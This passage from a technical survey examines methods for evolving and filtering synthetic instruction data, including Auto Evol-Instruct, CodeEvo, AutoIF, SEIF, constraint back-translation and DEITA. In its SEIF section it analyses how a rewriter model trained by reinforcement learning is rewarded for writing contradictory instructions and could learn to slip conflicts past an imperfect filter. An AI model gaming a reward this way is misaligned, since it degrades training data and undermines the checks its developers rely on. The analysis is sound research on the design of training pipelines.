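These gains are large, but GPT-4 supplied the training labels for both reward models, so it was now judging quality as well as rewriting problems and writing answers. It could be lenient with broken problems. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 ranked six problems by difficulty and clarity together. A question about reading novels, in which a year may have "12 or 13 months", came third, ahead of a clear question about running sprints. GPT-4's only criticism of the novels question was that the statement "could be clearer and more concise". A single ranking for both qualities can place an elaborate but defective problem above a sound easy one.

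### Searching for a rewriting prompt

Every new subject would need its own experts to write such rules. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Auto Evol-Instruct, a search over prompts that gives this work to a model as well.

Let $X$ be the seed dataset and $e$ a rewriting method, which in practice is a prompt. Let $X_e$ be the dataset that results from rewriting $X$ with $e$, and $Q(X_e)$ the performance of a model after fine-tuning on it. The aim is to find the best method:

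$$e^* = \arg\max_e \, Q(X_e)$$

Measuring $Q$ for even one prompt means rewriting a dataset, fine-tuning a model on it and testing the model. With the paper's default settings, the search compares 50 prompts, so this would be slow and expensive. It uses a cheaper measure instead and proceeds as follows:

1. The search starts from a general prompt that contains no rules for any subject. The rewriter has to list all the ways it can think of to make the given instruction harder, choose several, add 10 to 20 words, and correct anything unreasonable in the result.
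2. The rewriter applies the current prompt to a random batch of ten seeds.
3. A second model, GPT-4 in these experiments, compares the rewrites with the originals and describes what went wrong, for example that an instruction did not become more complex.
4. GPT-4 revises the prompt to prevent those problems. It carries out the diagnosis and revision five times with some randomness, which gives five candidate prompts.
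5. The rewriter tries each candidate on 50 other seeds and answers the results. A set of rules counts the failures, and the candidate with the lowest failure rate becomes the current prompt.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat up to ten times, or until the failure rate stops falling. The rewriter then applies the final prompt to the whole dataset.

The failure rate in step 5 is

$$\lambda(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{r \in R_e} F(r)$$

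where $D$ is the set of 50 test seeds, $R_e$ contains the answers to their rewritten versions, and $F(r)$ is 1 if the rules classify answer $r$ as a sign of failure and 0 otherwise.

The diagnosis in step 3 can find real faults. When Zeng and colleagues applied the first prompt to 200 problems from GSM8K, the second model flagged contradictions, irrelevant details and impossible arithmetic. In one chain of rewrites, Sandra has 36 oranges and Emily has seven times as many, but the text gives Emily 36 to the power of 7 instead of 252. The next rewrite kept the error and built on it. In another chain, a man may eat crackers only after 5 pm, "while standing on one foot, blindfolded, and reciting the alphabet backward", conditions that don't make the counting harder. For mathematics, the revised prompts called for variables, constants and conditions, much as rules written by a human might.

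### A low failure rate is not high performance

The search is meant to maximise $Q$, but step 5 minimises $\lambda$. This works only to the extent that prompts with few failures also produce good training data, and $\lambda$ is a crude measure of that because $F$ depends only on an answer's wording. For instance, an answer counts as a failure if it starts with "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, or if it contains "please provide".

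These rules do catch some broken instructions, including one of the paper's examples. The seed asks for a classification of a dog, a cat and an ant. The rewrite asks for seven categories and several criteria but leaves out the animals, and the answer writer replies that it has nothing to classify.

As with *WizardLM*'s rules, a confident answer passes whether or not it is correct. If the answer writer forgets the discount in the muffin problem and gets a saving of \$66, $F$ is 0, as it is for the correct \$42. An answer to the snake problem would also pass if it only repeated the instruction to multiply by the fraction and subtract. Conversely, the paper's examples of failure include a reply that asks which news service a program should use, which may be the most sensible response to an underspecified request.

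A prompt that left every instruction unchanged could also have a failure rate $\lambda$ close to zero, since ordinary seeds mostly get ordinary answers. $\lambda$ does not measure whether the instructions became harder. The second model is supposed to detect this problem during the diagnosis, but the choice between the five candidates depends on $\lambda$ alone.

With only 50 test seeds, the search will sometimes prefer a prompt by chance, because each failure changes $\lambda$ by two percentage points. If all five candidates had a true failure rate of 10% and their results were independent, the lowest measured rate among them would still be around 5% on average.

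Zeng and colleagues found that the student's GSM8K score rose at first with the number of steps but fell rapidly after about 12. They suspect that the prompt had accumulated superfluous instructions. The fall would also be expected if the search kept improving a substitute measure after that measure had stopped tracking the real goal. In either case, finding out when to stop required training students and measuring $Q$.

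### What the search gained

The clearest test of the search itself used 7,000 GSM8K problems as seeds, with GPT-3.5 as rewriter and Mistral-7B as student. The student scored 56.9 when trained on the seeds alone, 62.7 with data from the general first prompt, and 64.4 with data from the optimised prompt. The search added 1.7 points, or about 22 of the 1,319 test problems, which could be chance. Most of the gain came from the first prompt, which people had written. When the researchers started with a deliberately poor prompt, the search raised the score from 59.4 to 62.7, so it may be more useful for repairing a bad prompt than for improving a good one.

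The headline results compare the complete method with hand-written rules.

| Student | Seeds | Test | Seeds alone | Hand-written rules | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7,000 from GSM8K | GSM8K | 56.90 | 63.15 | 70.74 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,000 from GSM8K | GSM8K | 70.60 | 79.15 | 82.49 |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 20,000 from Code Alpaca | HumanEval | 57.90 | 61.59 | 65.85 |
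| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 20,000 from Code Alpaca | HumanEval | 72.00 | 73.20 | 77.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 from ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 84.08 | 86.67 | 84.41 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10,000 from ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 87.98 | 89.50 | 91.37 |

Auto Evol-Instruct won five of the six comparisons, with the largest margin in mathematics. On HumanEval, the 33-billion-parameter student's lead is seven problems. It is unclear which model rewrote the code instructions, because the paper's main text lists GPT-4 and its appendix lists GPT-3.5.

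Mathematics had the most room for improvement because *WizardLM*'s general rules suit it badly. Results in mathematics also depended heavily on which model rewrote the instructions. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 in that role, the Mistral student's score rose from 64.4 to 70.7 under Auto Evol-Instruct, but only from 61.4 to 63.2 under the hand-written rules. A stronger model evidently makes better use of a prompt that lets it choose the method.

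The paper claims that its score of 82.49 on GSM8K beats the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath, which scored 81.6 at the time. A later revision of *WizardMath* reports 92.8 for that size, though with far more problems and the additional reinforcement learning.

### Are the rewritten tasks harder?

All these methods assume that a rewriter can make a task harder when prompted to. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CodeEvo* with five participants who had programming experience. The participants rated the difficulty of three versions of the same task from 1 to 5: the seed, a rewrite by Evol-Instruct and a rewrite by CodeEvo, the paper's own method. CodeEvo's tasks had the highest average, about 3.5, followed by Evol-Instruct's and then the seeds. Evol-Instruct raised the average difficulty, but not consistently.

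This is weak evidence because the participants judged the tasks by impression, without solving them, and were told in their instructions that some tasks came from "a new framework". Still, the result fits the examples from *WizardMath*, where a rewrite can add words and conditions without making the problem harder.

CodeEvo tries to avoid this by having a model write a short plan before the task itself. The plan lists the programming concepts the new task should combine and describes how they should interact. That doesn't always work either. One seed task guarantees a certain input format, and CodeEvo's rewrite repeats the guarantee but also requires the program to handle input that breaks it.

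Another approach is to produce several rewrites and keep the best, instead of following a single path from each seed. *Tree-of-Evolution* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led the work on WizardCoder, allows each instruction up to three different successors in each of three rounds. A seed can therefore produce at most 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 instructions. Starting from 5,000 pieces of code from GitHub, the researchers used GPT-4o as the rewriter and obtained about 75,000 tasks.

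Each task's score is the sum of its difficulty, which a judge rates from 1 to 10, and its novelty. Novelty is the embedding distance to the most similar of the hardest tasks from other seeds. The rewriter receives the current task's score and must match or beat it, or the branch ends. This method selects individual tasks, rather than one prompt for a whole dataset as Auto Evol-Instruct does, so a single bad rewrite does less damage. But the difficulty score, like the ratings in *WizardLM*, may not separate hard tasks from broken ones. GPT-4o also wrote the answers, and the researchers treated running them as out of scope.

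### What running the code catches, and what it misses

Running a program without tests catches syntax errors, missing libraries and crashes, but it does not show that the program does what the instruction asks. For example, if the answer writer spells the field "colour" in the database query for red or blue clothes, but the database has "color", the query runs without an error and returns nothing.

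Unit tests catch many such mistakes by comparing the program's output with the expected output, but only in the cases they cover. Luo and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter WizardCoder scored 73.2% on HumanEval, which has about ten tests per problem, and 64.6% on an extended version with about 775. So roughly one in eight of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong. Programs that exceed a time limit are particularly easy to miss. The program that compares every pair finishes almost instantly on a list of five numbers, and only a test with a very long list would show that it is too slow.

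The more serious difficulty is that rewriting usually changes what the program has to do, so the seed's tests no longer apply and a model has to write new ones. If the same model writes the answer and the test, both can contain the same mistake. For example, if it calculates the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2 instead of 2.5, its program returns 2, its test checks for 2, and the program passes. A systematic error can thus get through a check that looks objective. Faulty tests also sometimes reject correct programs.

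Sun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add another check. One model writes a program with tests and runs them. A second model then reads the task, the program and the output, and looks for mistakes the tests may have missed. The first model gets up to three attempts at a correction, and if all fail, the second model writes an easier task. Only a small fraction of the data survived, and the share fell with each round. The share may have fallen because the tasks were becoming harder, but ambiguous or impossible tasks would also lower it.

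The checks appear to be worthwhile. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a capable student from 2025, on data from two 32-billion-parameter models. Training on 25,000 unchecked examples from Evol-Instruct lowered its HumanEval score from 82.9 to 79.2, while 17,000 checked examples from CodeEvo raised it to 83.7. When the much larger gpt-oss-120B wrote the data, even the unchecked examples raised the score slightly, to 84.5, and CodeEvo's raised it to 86.7. This fits the idea that unchecked answers do more harm when the teacher is only slightly stronger than the student. But each figure comes from a single run, and CodeEvo also writes its tasks differently, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

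*Tree-of-Evolution*, which trained its students on answers that nobody had run, offers another hint. Its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 75.0 on HumanEval, against 70.7 for Qwen's own fine-tuned model of the same size, but both scored 66.5 on the version with more tests. The student's programs therefore passed the original tests but failed the larger set more often than those of Qwen's model.

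Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*, keep the original tests. Their method, IFCodeEvolve, adds constraints on how to write the program, such as a maximum number of loops, without changing what the program is for. Each type of constraint is a template with blanks for the details and a small program that checks compliance by analysing the structure of the code. The seeds are 1,565 programming problems with existing solutions and tests.

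Constraints of this kind can easily conflict. A rule for naming variables, for example, may be incompatible with a ban on intermediate variables. IFCodeEvolve therefore adds one constraint at a time and has a model adapt the current solution to it. The method accepts the constraint only if the new solution passes the original tests and the checks for every constraint so far. That solution proves that the task is possible, at least by the standard of the tests. The student then attempts the task. If it fails, the task is hard enough to train on, and if it succeeds, the method adds another constraint. Without a verified solution, selecting tasks that the student fails would favour impossible ones.

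The students learned by reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, so the results are not directly comparable with the others. After three generations of data, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B met all the constraints in 61% of the problems in one benchmark, up from 28%. The share of problems in which its program both met the constraints and passed the tests rose much less, from 15% to 26%.

Huang and colleagues also have a model tighten any type of constraint that is too easy for the student. One rule produced this way requires variable names to contain digits. The rule can be checked, has been shown to be possible to satisfy, and is hard for the student, but few programmers would ask for it.

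## Adding constraints that can be checked: AutoIF, SEIF and constraints taken from existing answers

A program can check parts of a letter or a recipe, even though neither has unit tests. It can count the words, look for a forbidden comma or test whether the output is valid JSON. Requirements that a program can check are hard constraints, while those that take judgement, such as a friendly tone, are soft constraints. Both are easy to add to an instruction, but each one is another requirement that the answer may fail to meet.

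### How constraints combine

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) sorts complex instructions by their structure. Constraints can apply all at once, tasks can follow one another, a condition can determine which branch to follow, and any of these structures can contain the others. The table builds one instruction this way from the seed "Write a notice that the swimming pool will close from 3 to 14 March."

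| Structure | What the rewriter adds |
|---|---|
| All at once | Use at most 60 words and no commas, and keep a friendly tone. |
| By choice | If the closure lasts longer than a week, offer members a refund; otherwise, offer them a free drink. |
| In a chain | Then turn the notice into a text message, and translate the message into French. |
| Nested | Begin the text message with "Refund" if the notice should offer one, and with "Closed" if not. |

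The last addition is nested because it puts a choice inside one step of the chain. *WizardLM*'s constraint prompt adds one requirement after another, which usually produces only the first structure.

In the other structures, one mistake can spoil several requirements. The closure lasts twelve days, so the notice should offer a refund. An answer that offers a free drink may go on to an excellent text message in perfect French, but the pool can't use any of it. Wen and colleagues built this dependence into the scoring of their test, ComplexBench. Each requirement $q$ has a yes-or-no question, and $r_q$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The requirement counts as met only if the answer also meets all those it depends on, the set $\mathrm{Dep}(q)$:

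$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in \mathrm{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

By this measure, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 met 88% of the requirements when they applied all at once, 77% in chains, 77% in choices, and 68% when an instruction contained both chains and choices. GPT-3.5 met 68% of the requirements when given the whole instruction and 65% when given the steps one by one, perhaps because its errors accumulated. A model can also choose the correct branch by luck. In a test that changed the conditions so that the same instruction called for different branches, GPT-4 got every version fully right in only 14.9% of the groups with nested choices. These models are obsolete, but the dependence between requirements comes from the instructions and affects any model that makes mistakes.

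### How errors compound

Suppose that the answer writer meets each of five constraints with probability 0.9, and that its failures are independent. It meets all five with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so 41% of the answers break at least one rule. Now add a checker that passes 95% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. The share of wrong answers among those it keeps is

$$\frac{0.41 \times 0.20}{0.59 \times 0.95 + 0.41 \times 0.20} \approx 0.13$$

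With one constraint instead of five, the same checker would leave only about 2% wrong answers in the data. Adding constraints therefore makes the data worse, even though neither the answer writer nor the checker becomes less accurate.

In practice, failures are rarely independent. The next table keeps the average of 0.9 per constraint and the same checker, and changes only how the failures are distributed.

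| How the failures fall | Answers that meet all five | Wrong answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 13% |
| All on the same answers | 90% | 2% |
| Never two on the same answer | 50% | 17% |
| Half the instructions easy (0.98 per constraint), half hard (0.82) | 64% | 11% |

When the same answers fail several constraints, fewer answers fail overall. The third row is closer to what happens when meeting one constraint makes it harder to meet another, as with a tight word limit and a long list of points to mention.

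The last row is probably the most realistic. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) gave five open models prompts with up to five hard constraints and found that most of the models succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Adding a second answer writer would therefore recover fewer of the hard prompts than one might hope.

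In that row, 11% of the answers that the checker keeps are wrong on average, but the rate is 26% for hard instructions and 2% for easy ones. The checker also rejects more answers to hard instructions, so their share of the data falls from half to about 35%. Filtering thus partly reverses the increase in difficulty. This effect was much stronger in Pyatkin and colleagues' data. Only 6% to 26% of the answers, depending on the model, met every constraint. Of those that did, 54% were answers to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five.

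More wrong answers get through if the checker shares the answer writer's mistakes, as can happen when one model does both jobs. If the checker in the first calculation passed 60% of the bad answers instead of 20%, about 30% of the kept answers would be wrong. Adding a second, independent check as good as the first would reduce the share of wrong answers from the original 13% to 3%, but rerunning a checker that makes the same mistakes each time would not improve the data.

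### AutoIF: programs written by a model

Programs count words more reliably than language models do, but somebody has to write a program for each constraint. In AutoIF, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, a model does this too. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, describe the process, which runs as follows:

1. People write a small set of constraints, such as "Answer with words that begin with B", and a model rewrites them into many more.
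2. For each constraint, the model writes several checking programs and several test cases. A test case is a sample answer with the verdict it should receive.
3. The programs and test cases check each other. A program stays if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case stays if more than half of the programs agree with it.
4. The model reads each remaining program and describes in words what it checks. If a separate classifier finds that the description contradicts the original constraint, AutoIF discards the constraint.
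5. AutoIF attaches the remaining constraints to real user requests from ShareGPT. The model writes several answers, and those that satisfy more than half of the checking programs stay.
6. The model rates from 1 to 10 how well the request, the constraint and the answer fit together. Anything below 8 goes.

The last step is meant to filter out combinations such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit. A program can confirm that an answer has two words, but not that it is a news article. Only 26% to 34% of the samples passed this step, depending on the model.

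Steps 3 and 4 catch scattered mistakes better than systematic ones. If one program looks for a "b" anywhere in a word, the others will probably outvote it. But suppose most programs accept only a capital B, and the model has capitalised every word in its sample answers. Then "Bananas Baked Brown" passes and "bananas baked brown" fails. The description in step 4 would be "every word begins with a capital B", which is narrower than the original constraint but does not contradict it, so the faulty check passes both steps.

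Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on data from Qwen2-72B. The student's IFEval score, the share of prompts on which it met every constraint, rose only from 43.6 to 44.5 after supervised fine-tuning. Further training on its own passing and failing answers raised it to 46.6. Without any of the quality checks, the final score was 44.4. The checks account for most of the three-point gain, which amounts to only about 16 of 541 prompts. With GPT-4 as the teacher instead, the student reached 59.5.

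Results improved as answers had to satisfy a larger share of the programs, up to 80%, but were worse when answers had to satisfy all of them. Dong and colleagues see a trade-off between quality and quantity. Faulty programs would contribute to it by rejecting good answers.

Later models write better checkers. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs to check hard constraints, and regenerate them if too many in a sample were wrong. On a set of about 1,000 constraints, 96.3% of the final programs were correct. Errors still compound, because the instructions in the dataset have about four hard constraints on average. If faults are independent, the chance that all four programs are correct is $0.963^4$, or 86%, so roughly one instruction in seven would have a faulty checker.

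### SEIF: rewarding difficulty but not contradiction

Constraints can conflict even when every checker is perfect. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of constraint types that conflict, and Hong and colleagues use real requests to work out which constraints suit which kinds of task. Such lists are useful but incomplete. For example, suppose a text must have at most 30 words, exactly four sentences, and at least ten words in every sentence. Any two of these constraints can be met together, but all three cannot, because four sentences of at least ten words need at least 40 words.

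The danger is greater when a rewriter learns to make instructions difficult. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, train a rewriter and a student in turn by reinforcement learning. Both start from the same model, and frozen copies of the latest student act as filter and judge. The rewriter adds constraints to a seed instruction, the student answers, and the judge decides for each constraint whether the answer meets it. If $A$ is the share of constraints met, the rewriter's reward is

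$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - A & \text{if the filter finds the instruction valid} \\ 0 & \text{if the filter finds a conflict or another defect} \end{cases}$$

The student's reward is $A$. An answer that meets three of five constraints therefore earns the student 0.6 and the rewriter 0.4.

Without the filter, the rewriter would earn the most reward by writing impossible instructions. If a student meets each of five compatible constraints 90% of the time, the rewriter's average reward is 0.10. Suppose instead that two of the five conflict, as when the whole text must be in lower case but the second paragraph must begin with "Agreement". The student can meet only one of the two, so at least a fifth of the constraints always fail. The other three still fail 10% of the time, which brings the average reward to 0.26. The gap widens as the student improves, because it eventually learns to follow any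 possible instruction while the impossible ones keep failing.

An imperfect filter only partly removes this incentive. Ren and colleagues tested theirs on 400 instructions, half of which people had edited to contain a conflict, and it was right about 80% of the time. If it errs equally often in both directions, it lets through 80% of the sound instructions and 20% of the conflicting ones. The rewriter's average rewards in the example are then:

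| Student's success on each possible constraint | No filter: compatible constraints | No filter: one conflicting pair | With filter: compatible constraints | With filter: one conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

At 90%, the filter makes instructions that are hard but consistent earn a higher reward than contradictory ones, but at 98% the contradictory ones earn more again. The filter would have to improve along with the student, but its accuracy stayed at 79% to 80% over three rounds. The rewriter may also learn to produce the conflicts that the filter misses, and a test with human-made conflicts would not reveal this.

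In the experiments, the filter mattered a great deal. CFBench and FollowBench are tests that include soft constraints.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 | 47.0 | 55.1 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5.1's answers | 74.2 | 46.0 | 55.7 |
| SEIF without training the rewriter | 75.9 | 48.0 | 56.1 |
| SEIF without the filter | 75.4 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
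| SEIF | 78.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 |

Without the filter, the student did slightly worse on two of the three tests than it had before training. The full method's gains were modest but consistent. People comparing answers preferred the trained student's in 63% of cases and the original model's in 20%. Two more rounds of training added almost nothing.

Oddly, the list of constraint types available to the rewriter includes "contradictory constraints", with a five-character quotation of 1,000 words as the example, even though the filter exists to remove such contradictions.

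The filter also checks only for contradictions, and an instruction can be defective without one. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a sentence from these facts about a restaurant: it is called Midsummer House, serves Indian food, has a low customer rating and is near Café Rouge. By the third round, the rewriter has also added requirements for adjectives describing the ambience and a clause about the type of Indian cuisine. The data contains neither detail, so the student has to make them up. No two constraints conflict, and a judge that checks only the constraints would reward an invented detail such as "a cosy dining room" as much as a fact from the data.

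### How well judges check soft constraints

SEIF's judge agreed with people on about 73% of the constraints. Whether that is good depends on how many constraints the answers met. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) collected 842 instructions and about 6,000 answers from 16 models. For most of the instructions, people checked each answer against every constraint, and programs checked the rest. The answers met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would be right about three quarters of the time on this test, even though it caught no violations.

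The test therefore measures separately how well a judge detects violations. The F1 score, which is at most 1, combines the share of violations that the judge finds with the share of its objections that are justified. People who had not worked on the dataset scored 0.74, Gemini 3 Pro 0.68 and GPT-5.1 0.61. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that SEIF's judge started from in the experiments above, scored 0.15. It scored 0.80 at recognising constraints that an answer met, so its main weakness is probably that it approves answers that violate constraints.

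Judges did best on numbers and formats, which programs can often check anyway. They did worst on style and situational constraints, such as playing a role. Chains, choices and more constraints made judging harder. Better answers were also harder to judge, because their faults are less obvious. Newer models are probably better judges than those in the test, but they will also have better answers to judge.

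Most of the models ranked answers more accurately when they judged each constraint separately than when they compared whole answers. For one open model, GLM-4.6, taking the majority of seven verdicts also raised the rank correlation with human judgements from 0.42 to 0.48. Nine verdicts were no better than seven, presumably because the remaining mistakes were systematic.

Despite these weaknesses, leaving soft constraints unchecked seems to be worse. *VerIF* (2025) uses programs for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones. Without the programs, the student's IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 76.2. Without the judge, it fell to 74.7, and the CFBench score fell from 72 to 59.

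Hong and colleagues reduce the need for a judge by producing bad answers on purpose. They remove a soft constraint from the instruction or reverse it, so that "in an encouraging tone" might become "in a discouraging tone", and have a model answer the altered version. The student then learns to prefer the answer written for the original instruction over the other. The researchers know which answer should rank higher from how they made the pair, though they still use a model and human reviewers to confirm that the preferred answer is good.

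### Reading constraints off an existing answer

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, start from an existing answer and look for constraints that it already meets, because describing a text is easier than writing one that fits a description. If the answer is 340 words long and addresses beginners, the new instruction can ask for 300 to 400 words for beginners. Nobody has to write a new answer, and the existing one proves that the constraints are compatible.

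The researchers took 4,500 answers of more than 300 words from four public datasets. Llama-3-70B-Instruct listed constraints that each answer met and then checked its own list. For six types of constraint, including length, keywords and punctuation, a script read the value from the text instead. Each new instruction combines six to eight constraints, and the final dataset, Crab, has 13,500 examples. The researchers checked the constraints for 50 of the original answers by hand and found few errors.

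Errors can still compound here, but the error rate per constraint is lower. If the model gets one constraint in 50 wrong, all seven constraints are correct with probability $0.98^7$, or 87%. An answer writer that met each constraint 90% of the time would meet all seven in only 48% of cases.

The method doesn't correct the answers, and one of its four sources is the unchecked WizardLM data. For instance, the backwards advice about boiling an egg at altitude could be paired with the constraints "give a reason" and "use a single sentence" and meet both.

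A Mistral-7B student trained on Crab averaged 54.5 on IFEval and 43.3 on FollowBench. A Mistral-7B student trained on Conifer, a dataset for which GPT-4 wrote the instructions, constraints and answers, scored 53.9 and 44.9. Using an open model to extract constraints from existing answers worked about as well as having GPT-4 write everything, though the Crab student was weaker on style. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the researchers also trained the Crab student to name the constraints when given the instruction and answer.

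Constraints taken from an existing answer can give that answer away. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 Mini to extract constraints from news articles. For an article about a school protest, one constraint was to begin with high school students walking out of class across Alaska. Few people asking for an article would specify that, and a model can comply by copying the constraint into its text. With 39 such constraints, it can almost reassemble the original article. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on these constraints would reward this copying.

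Their remedy first has the model read two similar articles and list only the constraints that both meet. The opening then has to show students taking part in a protest, but no longer has to include details that occur in only one article. To find constraints that are too vague to require anything, the researchers then have a model write an article from the main task alone. This article already meets 50% to 60% of the shared constraints, and the model replaces those with harder ones.

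On 25 news tasks, the researchers compared this with constraints from a single article. They also checked how many constraints still held in a summary a quarter of the article's length, because they expected a constraint worked into the core of the article to survive summarising.

| Constraints from | Met by GPT-5 Mini | Still met in the summary | Met by Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7% | 48.4% | 50.7% |
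| Two articles, easy ones replaced | 78.2% | 46.5% | 38.1% |

The new constraints were harder, but GPT-5 Mini met them in the summary about as often as it had met the old ones. Of the constraints it met in the full article, the share it also met in the summary rose slightly, from 54% to 59%, though a summary can lose a detail that the article handled well. The constraints also became more natural. Two raters preferred human-written constraints by 59% to 36% when the model had read one article, but preferred the model's by seven percentage points under the new method. The raters agreed only 60% of the time, so this result is rather uncertain.

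The two articles prove that the shared constraints are compatible, but neither article has to meet the harder constraints that replace the easy ones, so compatibility is no longer guaranteed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the final constraints may contradict each other. They built a test and did not train a student on the new constraints, so it is still unknown whether such data would reduce copying.

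### Whether the skill carries over to new constraints

A student that trains on word limits and forbidden commas might learn to follow instructions precisely, or it might only learn to handle word limits and commas. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to tell the two apart. It has 300 prompts with 58 types of constraint that do not appear in IFEval, such as writing two statements for every question or making every *n*th word French. Many models of the time scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Hong and colleagues also found a gap in DeepSeek-v3.2, a later open model, which scored 86.4% on IFEval and 39.7% on IFBench.

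Some of this gap may be due to harder constraints rather than unfamiliar ones, so the training experiments are more informative. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, by reinforcement learning, using programs to check the answers. The training data used IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones, none of which occur in IFBench. The IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The skill evidently carried over partly, although the student still failed most of the IFBench prompts. *VerIF* reports a similar result with training data that has only five broad types of constraint. The student also improved on most of the other types in IFEval, though less than on those it had practised.

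Variety in the training data helped:

- **Types.** A larger and more varied set of constraint types improved the results on unfamiliar ones.
- **Values.** Students that had practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than students that had practised a range including both.
- **Number.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though IFEval has at most three and IFBench at most two.

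The training method also mattered. In a separate comparison on the same prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues either rewarded the student's own answers or trained it on pairs of good and bad answers from other models. Rewarding its own answers gave 89.7 on IFEval and 30.6 on IFBench, while training on pairs gave 79.7 and 29.3, so most of the advantage was on the familiar constraints in IFEval.

Training improved the constraint scores but made the answers worse overall. The trained Tülu student's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt was a question about the best price for a flower shop's plants, with added requirements to use certain words, highlight several passages and write at least 972 words. The student kept repeating the required words in bold, and the part of its answer that the paper prints never mentions the price. When the researchers added a reward for general quality,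 the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, erasing most of the progress on unfamiliar constraints.

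## Choosing among evolved instructions: difficulty, quality and variety in DEITA and Infinity Instruct

A rewriter can easily produce more instructions than a student needs. *WizardLM* trained on a random 70,000 of its 250,000 examples, so good rewrites were no more likely to be chosen than bad ones. DEITA, the method introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), scores each example for the complexity of its instruction and the quality of its answer, then selects high-scoring examples that do not resemble each other. It can select from any collection, but it uses instruction evolution to train the models that do the scoring.

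### How DEITA learns to score

The obvious way to score an instruction is to show it to ChatGPT and ask for a rating. Liu and colleagues found that such ratings bunch together. ChatGPT gave an 8 to "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals", and also to a rewrite several times as long. Rating hundreds of thousands of examples this way is also expensive. DEITA therefore has ChatGPT compare versions of the same example, and trains small models to imitate the results:

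1. ChatGPT rewrites 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times each, using *WizardLM*'s in-depth prompts. This gives six versions of each instruction.
2. ChatGPT sees all six versions in one prompt, and ranks and scores them for complexity. The birthday wish now gets a 1, and its rewrites get scores up to 6.
3. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters learns to predict the complexity score from the instruction alone.
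4. ChatGPT rewrites the answers in the same way, making each one more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed over five rounds. It ranks the versions, and a second small model learns to predict the quality score.

The comparisons separate the versions well, but each comparison covers only rewrites of the same instruction. The most elaborate version of a birthday wish can get the same score of 6 as the most elaborate version of a hard mathematics problem, so the scorer may learn to recognise heavily rewritten instructions rather than difficult ones.

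### The selection rule, with an example

Let $c(x)$ be the complexity score of example $x$ and $q(x)$ its quality score. DEITA sorts the pool by the product

$$s(x) = c(x) \, q(x)$$

and goes down the list. It turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. If $S$ is the set of examples chosen so far, $x$ joins it only if

$$\max_{z \in S} \, \mathrm{sim}(x, z) < 0.9$$

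where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The first example always gets in, and selection stops when $S$ reaches the desired size. (The paper prints this condition with a cosine *distance* below 0.9. Taken literally, that would keep near-duplicates and reject new topics, so the quantity must be a similarity.)

Suppose the pool has five examples and the student needs three. All the numbers are invented.

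| Instruction | $c$ | $q$ | $s$ | Highest similarity to those chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg at 2,000 metres for a soft yolk and a firm white? | 5 | 5 | 25 | none chosen yet | taken |
| At 2,000 metres, how many minutes does an egg need for a runny yolk and a set white? | 6 | 4 | 24 | 0.96 | skipped |
| Write a function that checks in linear time whether two numbers in a list add up to 10. | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.31 | taken |
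| Write a friendly notice of at most 60 words that the swimming pool will close for repairs. | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.42 | taken |
| Name three fruits. | 1 | 4 | 4 | not checked | set already full |

Selecting by score alone would give the student two versions of the egg question. The similarity rule replaces the second version with the swimming pool notice, which scores half as high but is about something else.

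### How far 6,000 examples went

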